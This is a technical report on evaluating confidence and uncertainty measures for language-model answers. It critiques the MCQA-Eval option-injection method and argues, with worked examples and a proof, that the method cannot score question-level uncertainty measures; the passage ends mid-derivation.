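# Testing uncertainty measures for language model generation, and why multiple-choice answer keys do not suffice

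## Confidence in one answer and uncertainty over many answers

Uncertainty estimation assigns a language model's output a number that indicates how far a user should trust it. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and usually draws each token from a probability distribution, so it can give different answers to the same question. Wrong answers read as fluently as right ones. Software built on these models can use this number to decide when to withhold an answer, look up documents first, or pass the question to a stronger model or a person.

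A team that adopts a score of this sort has to check that it really is worse where the model is unreliable. One way is to ask the model a large set of questions, mark the answers and see whether the bad scores fall on the wrong ones. The right form of the test depends on what the score rates, and researchers use overlapping names for two kinds of score. Some scores rate one particular answer, while others rate the question, based on the whole spread of answers that the model might give to it. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MCQA-Eval*, showed how to test scores for single answers with little effort, using the answer keys of multiple-choice questions, but they saw no straightforward way to extend the method to scores for the whole spread.

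### The two definitions

Later papers cite the definitions in *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023). An uncertainty measure, U(x), depends only on the question x and describes how spread out the predictive distribution is, meaning the probabilities the model gives to all the answers it could generate. A confidence measure, C(x, s), depends on both the question and one answer s. Neither has to be a probability or lie between 0 and 1. Most tests need only an ordering, in which C is higher for answers that deserve more trust and U is higher for questions whose answers deserve less.

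Their example uses a number instead of a text. Suppose the model's prediction follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The variance σ² is then an uncertainty measure. The negative z-score of a value y, −|y − μ|/σ, can serve as a confidence measure. It is 0 at the mean and falls as y moves away. With a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, the variance is 25 whatever y is, while the confidence is 0 for y = 20 and −2 for y = 30. A much wider Gaussian would also give its own mean a confidence of 0. This confidence measure can therefore rank candidate values for one prediction, but it can't be used to tell which of two predictions is more uncertain.

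Text works the same way. Suppose a model is asked ten times which planet has the most known moons. It gives the correct answer, Saturn, six times, Jupiter three times and Uranus once.

| Answer | Times in ten | Share p | −p ln p | Degree-based confidence C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn | 6 | 0.6 | 0.3065 | 0.6 |
| Jupiter | 3 | 0.3 | 0.3612 | 0.3 |
| Uranus | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2303 | 0.1 |

Shannon entropy, the sum of −p ln p over the different answers, is one way to measure the spread. Here it is 0.898 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones would give ln 10, or about 2.30.

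Lin and colleagues also propose a confidence measure and an uncertainty measure based on agreement between samples. They record a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of sampled answers. An answer's "degree", a term from graph theory, is the sum of its similarities to all the samples, including itself, and its confidence is that degree divided by the number of samples. If the similarity is 1 for the same planet and 0 for a different one, each Saturn answer matches six of the ten samples and gets a confidence of 0.6, each Jupiter answer gets 0.3, and the Uranus answer gets 0.1. The uncertainty is the average dissimilarity over all pairs. Of the 100 ordered pairs, 36 + 9 + 1 = 46 match, so the degree-based uncertainty is 1 − 0.46 = 0.54.

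A question thus has one U under any given measure and a separate C for each answer. The C of the most common answer does not determine U. If the model had answered Saturn six times and named four other planets once each, the confidence in Saturn would still be 0.6, but the entropy would rise from 0.898 to 1.228 and the degree-based uncertainty from 0.54 to 0.60.

### How the main measures work

The simplest confidence measure is sequence likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the whole answer. It is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. Computing it requires access to the token probabilities, which some commercial models do not expose. It also penalises length, since every further token multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1. Many implementations therefore average the log-probabilities over the tokens instead of summing them. Kuhn,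 Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, observe that this correction has succeeded empirically but has little theoretical justification. They add that its advantage is less clear where longer answers really are less certain.

Another method is to ask the model whether its answer is correct. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model propose an answer, then showed it that answer and recorded the probability it assigned to the answer being correct. They call this probability P(True). It is a confidence measure (C) because it applies to one particular answer. Performance improved when the prompt also listed several of the model's other attempts at the question.

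The same paper introduces P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", a similar-looking measure that takes different inputs. The researchers trained a model to predict, from the question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly. Because P(IK) involves no proposed answer, it has the form of a U when its sign is reversed. But it does not measure spread, since a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has no spread, yet its P(IK) should be close to zero.

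The degree-based measures use agreement among samples, which can be computed from the generated text alone. The similarity function can vary. Lin and colleagues tried Jaccard similarity, the number of words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in both. It is quick to compute but can rate two answers as similar even when a "not" reverses the meaning. They also tried a natural language inference classifier, a smaller model that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Similarities between real answers are seldom exactly 0 or 1. For a question about which city had Zeus as its patron god, "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same answer nor completely different ones. Other agreement measures exist only as a U, such as the number of distinct meanings among the samples (three, in the planet example). All of these measures fail when the software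 always picks the most probable token, because then every sample is identical.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, is the entropy of the predictive distribution after answers with the same meaning have gone into one group. Their example shows why the grouping matters. If a model gives probability 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "London", the entropy over the strings is 0.94, exactly what it would be with "Rome" in place of "It's Paris". Merging the two Paris answers brings it down to 0.33. The procedure has three steps:

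1. Sample a number of answers from the model.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question, as judged by an inference classifier or a language model.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

Grouping answers by meaning introduces errors of its own. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand, the classifier had judged equivalence correctly for 92.7% on the TriviaQA question set and 95.5% on CoQA. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes one such error. Asked when a broadcaster launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The algorithm put these answers in separate groups and so computed a high entropy, although the answers did not conflict.

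The planet example uses the "discrete" semantic entropy of Farquhar and colleagues, which ignores token probabilities and takes each group's share of the samples as its probability, so it works with models that return only text. Published values of semantic entropy can come from different estimators, which makes them hard to compare by name alone. The 2024 formula weights each group by its probability, while the one printed in the 2023 paper averages −log p over the groups with equal weight. With the sample shares as probabilities, the 2023 formula would give the planet question 1.34 instead of 0.898.

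### Turning one kind into the other

Averaging C over the sampled answers gives a U, because the average describes the question rather than any one answer. For the degree-based pair, the mean confidence of the ten planet answers is (6 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1)/10 = 0.46, and the uncertainty is 1 minus that, or 0.54. *Luq* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also averages 1 − C, for answers of a hundred words or more, but leaves out each answer's comparison with itself. On the planet sample, with similarities of 0 and 1, this raises the result from 0.54 to 0.60. Entropy is also an average over answers, since it is the expected value of the negative logarithm of the sequence likelihood.

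Lin and colleagues apply the recipe to P(True). The resulting average is formally a U because it takes no answer as input, but it measures how likely the model rates its answers to be correct, not how much they vary. If a model gives the same answer ten times out of ten and assigns it a P(True) of 0.2, the question gets a high uncertainty score even though the answers are identical.

C cannot be calculated from U. For example, 0.54 alone is not enough to recover the values 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Some papers have nonetheless used U(x) to predict whether a particular answer is right, which gives Saturn and Uranus the same score. Lin and colleagues call this practice problematic and found that confidence is more reliable for judging single answers.

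### Correctness, AUROC and AUARC

Most tests of either kind of score require knowing which answers were right. A correctness function f(s; x) is any rule that labels a generated answer, usually 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. Human markers are the most reliable and the most expensive. Automatic rules either measure the word overlap between the answer and a reference answer and apply a threshold, or use another language model as the judge. All of them make mistakes. Liu and colleagues cite work in which automatic marking agreed with humans only about 85% of the time on popular question sets. A U has no single answer to mark, so its natural target is the expected accuracy, which is the share of the model's sampled answers to one question that are correct. For the planet question, the expected accuracy is 0.6.

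AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct item gets a better score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. Suppose four answers have confidences 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and the first and third are correct. Of the four pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, the correct answer has the higher confidence in all but one (0.6 and 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing them all by ten would leave it unchanged, so it cannot show whether a measure's values are systematically too high.

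AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, simulates a system that declines to answer. It is the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the system rejects more and more of the lowest-scored ones. With the same four answers, accuracy is 1/2 when the system keeps all of them, 2/3 after it drops the lowest, 1/2 after it drops two, and 1 when only the top answer is left, an average of 0.67. A perfect ordering of these answers would reach 0.79, and a random one would average 0.5, the accuracy without any rejection. AUARC also accepts fractional labels such as expected accuracy, whereas AUROC in its usual form requires binary ones. However, AUARC depends heavily on the model's initial accuracy. An AUARC of 0.85 may be excellent for a weak model but poor for a strong one, so it is hard to interpret without the random and perfect values. Farquhar and colleagues report a nearly identical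 quantity called AURAC.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A model's answers may vary widely because the question has more than one valid answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of asking, in 2023, when the Philadelphia Eagles last won the Super Bowl. The game took place in February 2018 but belonged to the 2017 season, so either year is defensible, and a perfectly informed model might divide its answers evenly between them, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself, because several answers are valid or the outcome is random. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know, and better training could reduce it. The planet question has one right answer, so its 0.898 nats are epistemic. Entropy alone does not distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty.

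Papers use the terms for kinds of uncertainty differently, which can mislead readers. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) uses a standard decomposition in which total uncertainty is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part, and the aleatoric part is the entropy of the predictive distribution under a given model. Semantic entropy then counts as aleatoric, and so would the 0.898 nats of the planet question, because the calculation uses the model's distribution as given and does not test whether a better-informed model would spread its answers less. Farquhar and colleagues decline to separate the two parts, yet they use the same quantity to catch errors that arise from missing knowledge. Kuhn and colleagues leave the epistemic part aside because it is hard to estimate for very large models and requires special methods and extra computation.

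Baan, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, reject the dichotomy because, in their view, it merges where uncertainty comes from (the data or the model) with whether anyone can reduce it. Variation among human-written answers comes from the data and is therefore supposedly irreducible, but clearer instructions to the writers can reduce it. This is a sound objection to the vocabulary, but the older distinction still matters in practice when testing a U, because a measure can correctly report a wide spread on the Super Bowl question even if every answer the model gave was acceptable.

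### Confidence and uncertainty as antonyms

Zhang and colleagues note that many studies treat confidence and uncertainty as opposites and use the words interchangeably. Even Liu and colleagues, who depend on the distinction, caption one ranking of confidence measures as a ranking of "uncertainty quantification methods".

*Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) treats uncertainty as the opposite of confidence for a practical reason, while acknowledging that the two differ. Its method is meant to estimate whether a model can handle a question before the model generates any tokens. Uncertainty in the strict sense would require the distribution over all plausible answers, such as Paris, Toulouse and Lyon for the capital of France, and a method that generates no answers cannot list them. Instead, the method asks the model whether it can answer accurately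 and combines the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" at different layers and positions in the network. On a set of mathematical word problems, this took 0.3 seconds per question, while several measures that need generated answers took from nearly 10 seconds to more than 180.

This is fairly harmless in their test because they mark only one answer per question, the one the model produces when it always takes the most probable token. Correctness is then a property of the question, and a low C and a high U lead to the same decision, to abstain or to seek help. This equivalence no longer holds when a test marks several answers to the same question. They also write scores for a specific answer as U(x, y), although under the definitions of Lin and colleagues these would be confidence measures with the sign reversed. The inputs of the function are therefore a safer guide to what a paper has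 tested than the word "confidence" or "uncertainty" in its title.

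## Scoring a confidence measure with multiple-choice options

The usual test of a confidence measure needs a correctness function to mark the model's answers. Liu and colleagues designed MCQA-Eval to avoid using one. A language-model judge can rate how well an answer matches the reference, but the tester still has to choose a threshold above which the answer counts as correct. On QASC, a set of eight-option commonsense questions, raising this threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 moved one measure from fourth to first among six, and another from third to last. Judges also disagree with one another, and *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* reports substantial disagreement among commonly used correctness functions. Marking can also be slow. The judge in the QASC test, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, took about 2.5 hours to mark 20 answers to each of 926 questions.

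Liu and colleagues also simulated noisy labels to support their claim that marking errors distort the comparison between measures. For example, the four answers with confidences 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 give an AUROC of 0.75 when the first and third are correct. If the marker wrongly rejects the third answer, the AUROC rises to 1, and if it wrongly rejects the first instead, the AUROC falls to 0.33.

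Over thousands of answers, labelling errors unrelated to the scores move every measure's AUROC towards 0.5. Suppose 15% of the answers labelled correct are really wrong and 15% of those labelled incorrect are really right. A true AUROC of A then becomes 0.5 + 0.7(A − 0.5) on average, which turns 0.80 into 0.71 and 0.75 into 0.675. The better measure still scores higher on average, but the gap shrinks from 0.05 to 0.035, so chance can more easily reverse the order. Labelling errors related to the scores are more harmful. For example, if a word-overlap rule rejects long correct answers because of their extra words, its mistakes count as successes for sequence likelihood, which also gives long answers low scores.

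### The procedure

The answer key of a multiple-choice question already labels every option, so Liu and colleagues score the options instead of the model's own answers. This is option injection:

1. Choose a question set with exactly one correct option per question.
2. Write each question as a free-form prompt without its options. Liu and colleagues used the instruction "Provide a concise answer to the following question in a short phrase".
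3. Insert one option where the model's answer would go, compute C(x, o) for that option o, and repeat for the other options.
4. Label each option 1 or 0 from the answer key.
5. Pool the options of all the questions and compute the AUROC.

One QASC question asks in what terms people generally describe climate. The options include "sand" and the correct answer, "local weather conditions". The prompt omits the list of options and their letters. The tester scores "sand" and "local weather conditions" in separate runs, each as if it were the model's own answer. A question such as "Which of these statements is true?" makes no sense without its options, so the tester has to rewrite it or leave it out.

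Pooling the options from all questions makes the test stricter than checking whether the measure ranks the correct option first within each question. The measure must also score each correct option above the wrong options of every other question, as it would have to in a system that applies a single threshold to all its answers. A tester who cares only about the order within a question can compute the AUROC for each question and average the results.

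### Measures that use the model's probabilities

To compute an option's sequence likelihood, the tester runs the model on the prompt followed by the option and multiplies the probabilities of the option's tokens. This requires no new code because, as Liu and colleagues point out, existing implementations already score generated answers this way, by feeding the finished text back through the model.

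Options for the same question often differ in length, which strongly affects their likelihood. Suppose the model gives "sand", a single token, a probability of 0.05, and gives the three tokens of the correct option, "local weather conditions", probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.7. The product for the correct option is 0.042, so sequence likelihood ranks "sand" first. The geometric mean, which corrects for length, is 0.35 for the correct option and 0.05 for "sand". The exact wording of an option also matters, since the model may give a higher probability to a different wording of the same answer.

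For P(True), the tester puts the option into the prompt as the "possible answer". Injecting the option this way changes very little, because the model always assesses a proposed answer in P(True).

### Measures that use agreement among samples

An agreement-based measure has to compare the option with answers that the model really generated. Liu and colleagues' Algorithm 1 therefore begins by sampling n answers to the free-form prompt and recording the similarity of every pair. It then adds one option to the samples, computes the similarities between that option and the n answers, and derives the option's confidence from the enlarged set. Before adding the next option it returns to the original samples. For the degree-based measure, the result is

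C(x, o) = (1 + the sum of the similarities between o and the n samples) / (n + 1),

where the 1 is the option's similarity to itself.

Suppose the planet question comes with the options Saturn, Jupiter, Uranus and Neptune. With the same ten samples and the same similarities of 1 or 0 as before, the scores are:

| Option | Matching samples | Confidence C | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn | 6 | 7/11 = 0.64 | correct |
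| Jupiter | 3 | 4/11 = 0.36 | incorrect |
| Uranus | 1 | 2/11 = 0.18 | incorrect |
| Neptune | 0 | 1/11 = 0.09 | incorrect |

The correct option scores higher than all three incorrect ones, so the AUROC for this question is 1. Neptune's score of 1/11 comes entirely from its match with itself, because the model never mentioned it. Any other option missing from the samples would get the same score. If the model had answered Jupiter all ten times, Jupiter would score 1 and Saturn would tie with Uranus and Neptune at 1/11, for an AUROC of 0.33. A graded similarity function could break such ties, but not necessarily in favour of the right answer.

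Adding the options one at a time keeps them from supporting each other. If a question offered both "local weather" and "local weather conditions", adding the two together would raise the score of each, even if the model had never generated anything like them. The similarities among the samples do not change from one option to the next, so the tester computes them only once. With 20 samples and eight options, this takes 190 comparisons among the samples and 160 between samples and options, whereas recomputing everything for each option would take 1,680. The tester still has to generate the 20 samples, so for these measures option injection saves only the work of marking answers. Liu and colleagues leave the samples themselves out of the AUROC because nobody has checked whether they are correct.

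### The experiments

Liu and colleagues tested four open models on five question sets, which together supplied more than 26,000 labelled options. The models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Phi-4 14B and Qwen2.5 32B, all released by the end of 2024.

| Question set | Subject | Questions | Options per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1,221 | 5 |
| QASC | Commonsense reasoning | 926 | 8 |
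| MedQA | Medical board examinations | 1,000 | 5 |
| RACE-m | Reading comprehension, easier | 1,000 | 4 |
| RACE-h | Reading comprehension, harder | 1,000 | 4 |

Six of the twelve measures use agreement among samples. Three are degree-based (Deg), and three (Ecc) represent the answers as points in a space derived from their similarities and give more confidence to points near the centre. Each type has three versions, which base similarity on shared words (J), entailment (E) or contradiction (C). The remaining six measures are sequence likelihood, its length-corrected version (which the paper calls perplexity), P(True), and three that weight some tokens more than others (TokenSAR, CSL and CSL-Next).

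The best agreement-based measure depended on the question set. With all four models, Ecc(E) ranked first of the six on CommonsenseQA and QASC and last on MedQA. Its AUROC for Qwen2.5 was 0.82 on CommonsenseQA but 0.55 on MedQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may be unable to generate useful samples or probabilities on the harder sets, and that the similarity functions may also distinguish medical answers poorly. They recommend choosing questions that suit the model's ability, so that differences between measures are visible. This makes sense for comparing measures, but someone who plans to use a measure on medical questions needs to know that it works badly there.

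P(True) varied the most between models, as its AUROC values show:

| Model | CommonsenseQA | QASC | MedQA | RACE-m | RACE-h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.623 | 0.662 | 0.547 | 0.640 | 0.613 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.828 | 0.861 | 0.775 | 0.821 | 0.795 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.862 | 0.845 | 0.869 | 0.905 | 0.872 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.899 | 0.890 | 0.801 | 0.560 | 0.528 |

Liu and colleagues think that P(True) improves as models become more capable in general. The jump from Llama 2 to the newer models fits this, but Qwen2.5 does not. It is the largest of the four models, yet it scores close to chance on both reading sets, where Phi-4 reaches about 0.9. The prompt or the set-up may be responsible, but we cannot tell from these results.

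The paper also reports AUARC, whose values look low because most options are wrong by design. On QASC only one option in eight is correct, so a random ordering gives 0.125 and a perfect one about 0.385. The 0.330 for P(True) with Qwen2.5 is therefore a good result. However, some of the printed AUARC values must be wrong. The Llama 2 values for RACE-h are identical to those for RACE-m on all twelve measures, although the AUROC values differ. With Phi-4 on CommonsenseQA, Ecc(E) has an AUROC of 0.807 and an AUARC of 0.193, but when one option in five is correct, that AUROC implies an AUARC of at least about 0.28.

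With option injection, a measure can have a low calibration error and still be poor at telling correct options from incorrect ones. Calibration error is the average gap between a measure's confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Since many of the measures are not on a probability scale, Liu and colleagues first replaced each score with the share of correct options among those with similar scores. After this step, Ecc(C) has a calibration error of only 0.006 with Llama 2 on MedQA, but its AUROC is 0.537, barely above chance. Similarly, a measure that gave every option in a five-option question a confidence of 0.2 would have no calibration error but would be useless for telling the options apart. The recalibrated values also do not apply to generated answers, because the share of correct options depends on how many options the test's designers wrote rather than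 on how often the model answers correctly.

### Comparison with marked answers

To see whether option injection agrees with the usual test, Liu and colleagues ran both on QASC. For the usual test, gpt-4o-mini compared each generated answer with the correct option, and they applied thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to its ratings. The agreement-based measures came out in these orders:

| Place | Marked, 0.5 | Marked, 0.7 | Marked, 0.9 | Option injection |
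|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deg(C) | Deg(C) | Ecc(E) | Ecc(E) |
| 2 | Deg(E) | Deg(E) | Deg(E) | Deg(E) |
| 3 | Ecc(E) | Ecc(C) | Deg(C) | Deg(J) |
| 4 | Ecc(C) | Ecc(E) | Deg(J) | Deg(C) |
| 5 | Deg(J) | Deg(J) | Ecc(J) | Ecc(J) |
| 6 | Ecc(J) | Ecc(J) | Ecc(C) | Ecc(C) |

Six measures form 15 pairs. Option injection puts 14 of these pairs in the same order as the marked test does at 0.9, but only nine at 0.5 and eight at 0.7. For the six measures that use the model's probabilities, the two tests agree on all 15 pairs at 0.9, 13 at 0.5 and 11 at 0.7.

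Liu and colleagues say that their method aligns with the marked ranking at 0.9. This is slightly too strong for the agreement-based measures, where third and fourth place swap. Those two measures are not close under option injection, which gives Deg(J) an AUROC of 0.669 and Deg(C) 0.620. The ranking of the probability-based measures matches exactly, but this is partly luck. TokenSAR, perplexity and CSL take second, third and fourth place with AUROCs of 0.777, 0.776 and 0.775. Each value has a standard error of roughly 0.01. The standard error of the difference between two measures on the same options is smaller, but gaps this narrow could still easily reverse on another 926 questions.

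The larger problem is the choice of 0.9. Liu and colleagues concede that it is unclear which threshold gives the most reliable ranking. There is some reason to expect a strict threshold to agree best with option injection, since an injected correct option matches the reference word for word and a strict threshold accepts only generated answers that come close to the reference. But to show that either test is right, we would need an independent standard, such as human labels for the same generated answers. If 0.5 were the better threshold, the same comparison would count against option injection.

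The comparison also covers only part of the experiments. Both option-injection rankings match the AUROC values on QASC for Llama 2, but for no other model. P(True) ranks last among the probability-based measures for Llama 2, but first on QASC for the other three models. So no test with marked answers shows the paper's most striking result, the strength of P(True) in newer models.

Other researchers do not seem to have filled these gaps by late 2026, and no independent replication appears to be in print. *Publications* (2025), Arizona State University's list of co-author Hua Wei's papers, still listed MCQA-Eval as a preprint after an update in June 2026. *Xiaoou Liu*, the first author's page in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of computational linguistics papers, lists several of his 2026 papers but not this one.

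### Answers the model did not write

Liu and colleagues justify option injection by arguing that a robust confidence measure should work on any answer the model could in principle produce under its generation settings, even if it did not generate that answer. This is true but weak, because the model may be very unlikely to produce some options. If an option has a probability of one in a million, a tester who draws 20 samples per question would expect to see it once in 50,000 repetitions. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which reduces the probability of some options to zero.

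In practice, a confidence measure needs to separate the right and wrong answers that the model actually gives. A measure that rejects an easy wrong option such as "sand" may still fail on the plausible mistakes a model makes by itself. But exam writers also design wrong options to tempt people, and these can be harder to reject than the model's own errors. The AUROC on injected options can therefore be higher or lower than the AUROC on generated answers, and the method provides no way to tell which.

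The two tests also weight mistakes differently. In the version of the planet example where the model always answers Jupiter, a test on the ten generated answers records ten wrong answers with the highest possible confidence. Option injection records only one, plus two wrong options with the lowest possible confidence. It gives a mistake the model makes every time the same weight as one it never makes, so it may understate the harm from confident, repeated errors. A tester can roughly gauge the mismatch by counting how many injected options resemble at least one sampled answer. In the original planet example, three of the four do.

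Liu and colleagues accept much of this. They present MCQA-Eval as a complement to the usual test and say that anyone evaluating a measure on a specific model's own output should not skip the generation step. Within these limits, they are right that a measure that does well only on generated answers or only on injected ones should be examined more closely.

The "gold-standard" labels of the paper's title depend on the quality of the question set. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber find that multiple-choice sets suffer from leakage, unanswerable questions, shortcuts and saturation. An unanswerable question puts a wrong label into the test, as a careless marker would. Leakage, where the test questions were in the model's training text, could especially distort sequence likelihood, because the model may have memorised the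 correct option word for word. Shortcuts are clues that let a model pick the right option without knowing the subject. If correct options tended to be shorter, for example, sequence likelihood would score better because it favours short answers.

Some confidence measures have to be trained. A linear probe, for example, is a simple classifier that learns to predict correctness from the model's internal activations, usually on answers the model generated. Liu and colleagues warn that such probes may do systematically worse on injected options, though they add that one could count the ability to generalise as part of the test. None of their twelve measures is a trained probe, so their experiments do not test this.

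Work on other kinds of shift suggests that the warning is reasonable. *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift* (2026) trained confidence estimators on a base model's step-by-step outputs and tested them on the same model's outputs after reinforcement learning. The existing estimators did poorly, mainly because of the shift, and the two versions' internal representations occupied visibly different regions. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), a trained confidence component learned features that carried over to later versions of a model "sometimes but unreliably".

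A shift can also make confidence measures less useful in practice without changing how they rank against each other. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) tested a trained confidence component on question sets from outside its training domain, and it still ranked answers better than the competing methods. But the share of answers a system could accept with 95% of the accepted answers correct fell from 62.1% to 20.7%, even when the threshold was chosen on the new data. Part of the drop came from the language model, which answered 65% of the new questions correctly, compared with 81% before.

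These studies changed the model or the subject matter, but none injected answers from outside. They show that trained measures can be sensitive to where their inputs come from, but not how much worse a probe would do on multiple-choice options. A tester can measure this by running the probe on generated and injected answers to the same questions. If it does well on the generated answers and badly on the injected ones, the poor result may reflect the unfamiliar text rather than a failure on the answers it will score in use.

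## Why the same procedure cannot score an uncertainty measure

Liu and colleagues write in their limitations section that they "do not see a straightforward adaption to uncertainty measures". They give no argument for this, though they remark that consistency-based uncertainty measures may need generated answers, because the divergence between those answers signals uncertainty. Their experiments also leave out scores defined only as a U, such as semantic entropy and the number of distinct meanings. The derivations and worked examples below are new to this report unless a source is cited.

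### One score for every option

Option injection needs a separate score for each option, but U(x) has no place for an option. The entropy of the ten planet answers is 0.898, so Saturn, Jupiter, Uranus and Neptune would all receive 0.898. If a tester carries on anyway and pools the options of many questions, the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whenever each question has K options and exactly one of them is correct. The proof has four steps:

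1. AUROC compares every correct option with every incorrect one. The correct option wins if its U is lower and loses if its U is higher, and a tie counts half.
2. Two options of the same question have the same U, so all comparisons within a question are ties and average one half.
3. Take two different questions, A and B, where A has the lower U. A's correct option wins against the K − 1 incorrect options of B, and B's correct option loses to the K − 1 incorrect options of A. The wins and losses cancel, leaving an average of one half. If A and B have the same U, all these comparisons are ties.
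4. Every comparison falls under step 2 or step 3, so the average over all of them is one half.

For example, suppose two questions have four options each and U values of 0.2 and 1.1. Comparing each of the two correct options with each of the six incorrect ones gives 12 pairs. The first question's correct option ranks higher in three pairs, the second question's correct option ranks lower in three, and the other six pairs are ties. The AUROC is (3 + 6/2)/12 = 0.5.

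The proof makes no assumption about how the tester obtained U, so it holds for semantic entropy, for a perfect score that equals the model's true error rate on each question, and for the number of letters in the question. An AUROC of 0.5 is therefore no evidence that an uncertainty measure is poor.

The other metrics in MCQA-Eval become constants too. Rejecting the options with the highest U removes whole questions, each with one correct option and K − 1 incorrect ones, so the accuracy of the remaining options stays at 1/K. If the cut-off falls inside a question, breaking the tie at random still gives 1/K on average. The AUARC is therefore 0.125 on QASC and 0.2 on CommonsenseQA for any U. Recalibration would change every value to 1/K, making the calibration error zero. Liu and colleagues also report rank-calibration error, which measures whether better scores go with higher accuracy. Because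 accuracy is the same at every score, this error is about one half for any U with few ties.

The closest published result concerns repeated attempts at mathematical problems. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits pooled AUROC into comparisons within a problem and comparisons between problems, and proves that a score that depends only on the problem has a within-problem AUROC of exactly 0.5. Its between-problem AUROC can still be high, because a model solves some problems more often than others. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten generated responses to each. Nine responses to the first question are correct, and all ten receive a score of 1. One response to the second question is correct, and all ten receive a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.5 within each question but 0.9 when the responses are pooled.

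Option injection removes the difference that produces this 0.9. If the tester injected four options for each of the two questions, one option in four would be correct for each question, however well the model could answer it. The people who wrote the options would then determine the share of correct answers.

With generated answers, differences between questions can help a lot in predicting which answers are correct. Bulut reports that a proxy for problem difficulty that ignored the reasoning being judged reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873 on 192,000 outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Zhou and colleagues tested four scores based on token probabilities with five models. In every combination, the score was better at identifying questions the model tends to get right than at picking the right response to a single question. Lin and colleagues found that ordering TriviaQA questions by the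 number of distinct meanings among the model's answers raised one Llama model's AUARC to 0.79, from 0.61 for a random order. On injected options, the same ordering could not have improved on chance.

### Question sets with unequal options

Wins and losses cancel in step 3 only if every question has the same ratio of correct to incorrect options. If question A has a lower U than question B, the wins equal A's correct options times B's incorrect ones, and the losses equal B's correct options times A's incorrect ones. When the ratios differ, the AUROC can move away from 0.5, but because of how the question set is designed.

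The number of options also varies in real question sets. MMLU-Pro, a large set covering many academic subjects, has 4 to 10 options per question, according to *I-CALM* (2026). ScienceQA has 2 to 4, according to *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Suppose that the question with a U of 0.2 has four options, the one with a U of 1.1 has ten, and each has one correct option. There are now nine wins, three losses and 12 ties, so the AUROC is 0.625. If the option counts are swapped, the AUROC is 0.375.

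The free-form prompt leaves out the options, so their number can't have influenced the model, but it can still correlate with something that did, such as the subject. If the physics questions in a set had ten options and the history questions had four, any U that was usually higher for physics would tend to score above 0.5.

Varying the number of correct options can even push a good measure below chance. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) introduces a benchmark of factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. Suppose a tester takes one question with a single correct answer and another with six, and adds four wrong options to each. A model that knows all the answers and divides its samples evenly among them has an entropy of 0 on the first question and ln 6, or 1.79, on the second. Both values describe the spread of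 valid answers exactly. But if each option is scored by its question's entropy, there are 56 ways to pair a correct option with a wrong one, and the correct option has the lower entropy in only four. It has the higher entropy in 24 and the same entropy in 28, which gives an AUROC of 0.32.

Computing the AUROC within each question and averaging the results removes this artefact, but it also returns every U's AUROC to 0.5, since all the comparisons are ties. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) uses a similar average for data made up of unlike parts, because a pooled AUROC favours any score that is merely higher on the easier parts.

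### Adding the option to the samples

For agreement-based confidence measures, MCQA-Eval already adds each option to the model's sampled answers. A tester could do the same with an uncertainty measure by adding one option, recomputing U, and checking whether the correct option gives the lowest value. In the planet example, this works as follows:

| Option added | Group sizes afterwards | Entropy | Change from 0.898 |
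|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn | 7, 3, 1 | 0.860 | −0.04 |
| Jupiter | 6, 4, 1 | 0.916 | +0.02 |
| Uranus | 6, 3, 2 | 0.995 | +0.10 |
| Neptune | 6, 3, 1, 1 | 1.121 | +0.22 |

The options now have different scores, and the correct one has the lowest entropy, so the AUROC for this question is 1. But a score that takes both a question and an option is a confidence measure by definition. In this case it ranks the options of a question exactly as the degree-based confidence does. If an option matches k of the n samples, the new entropy is

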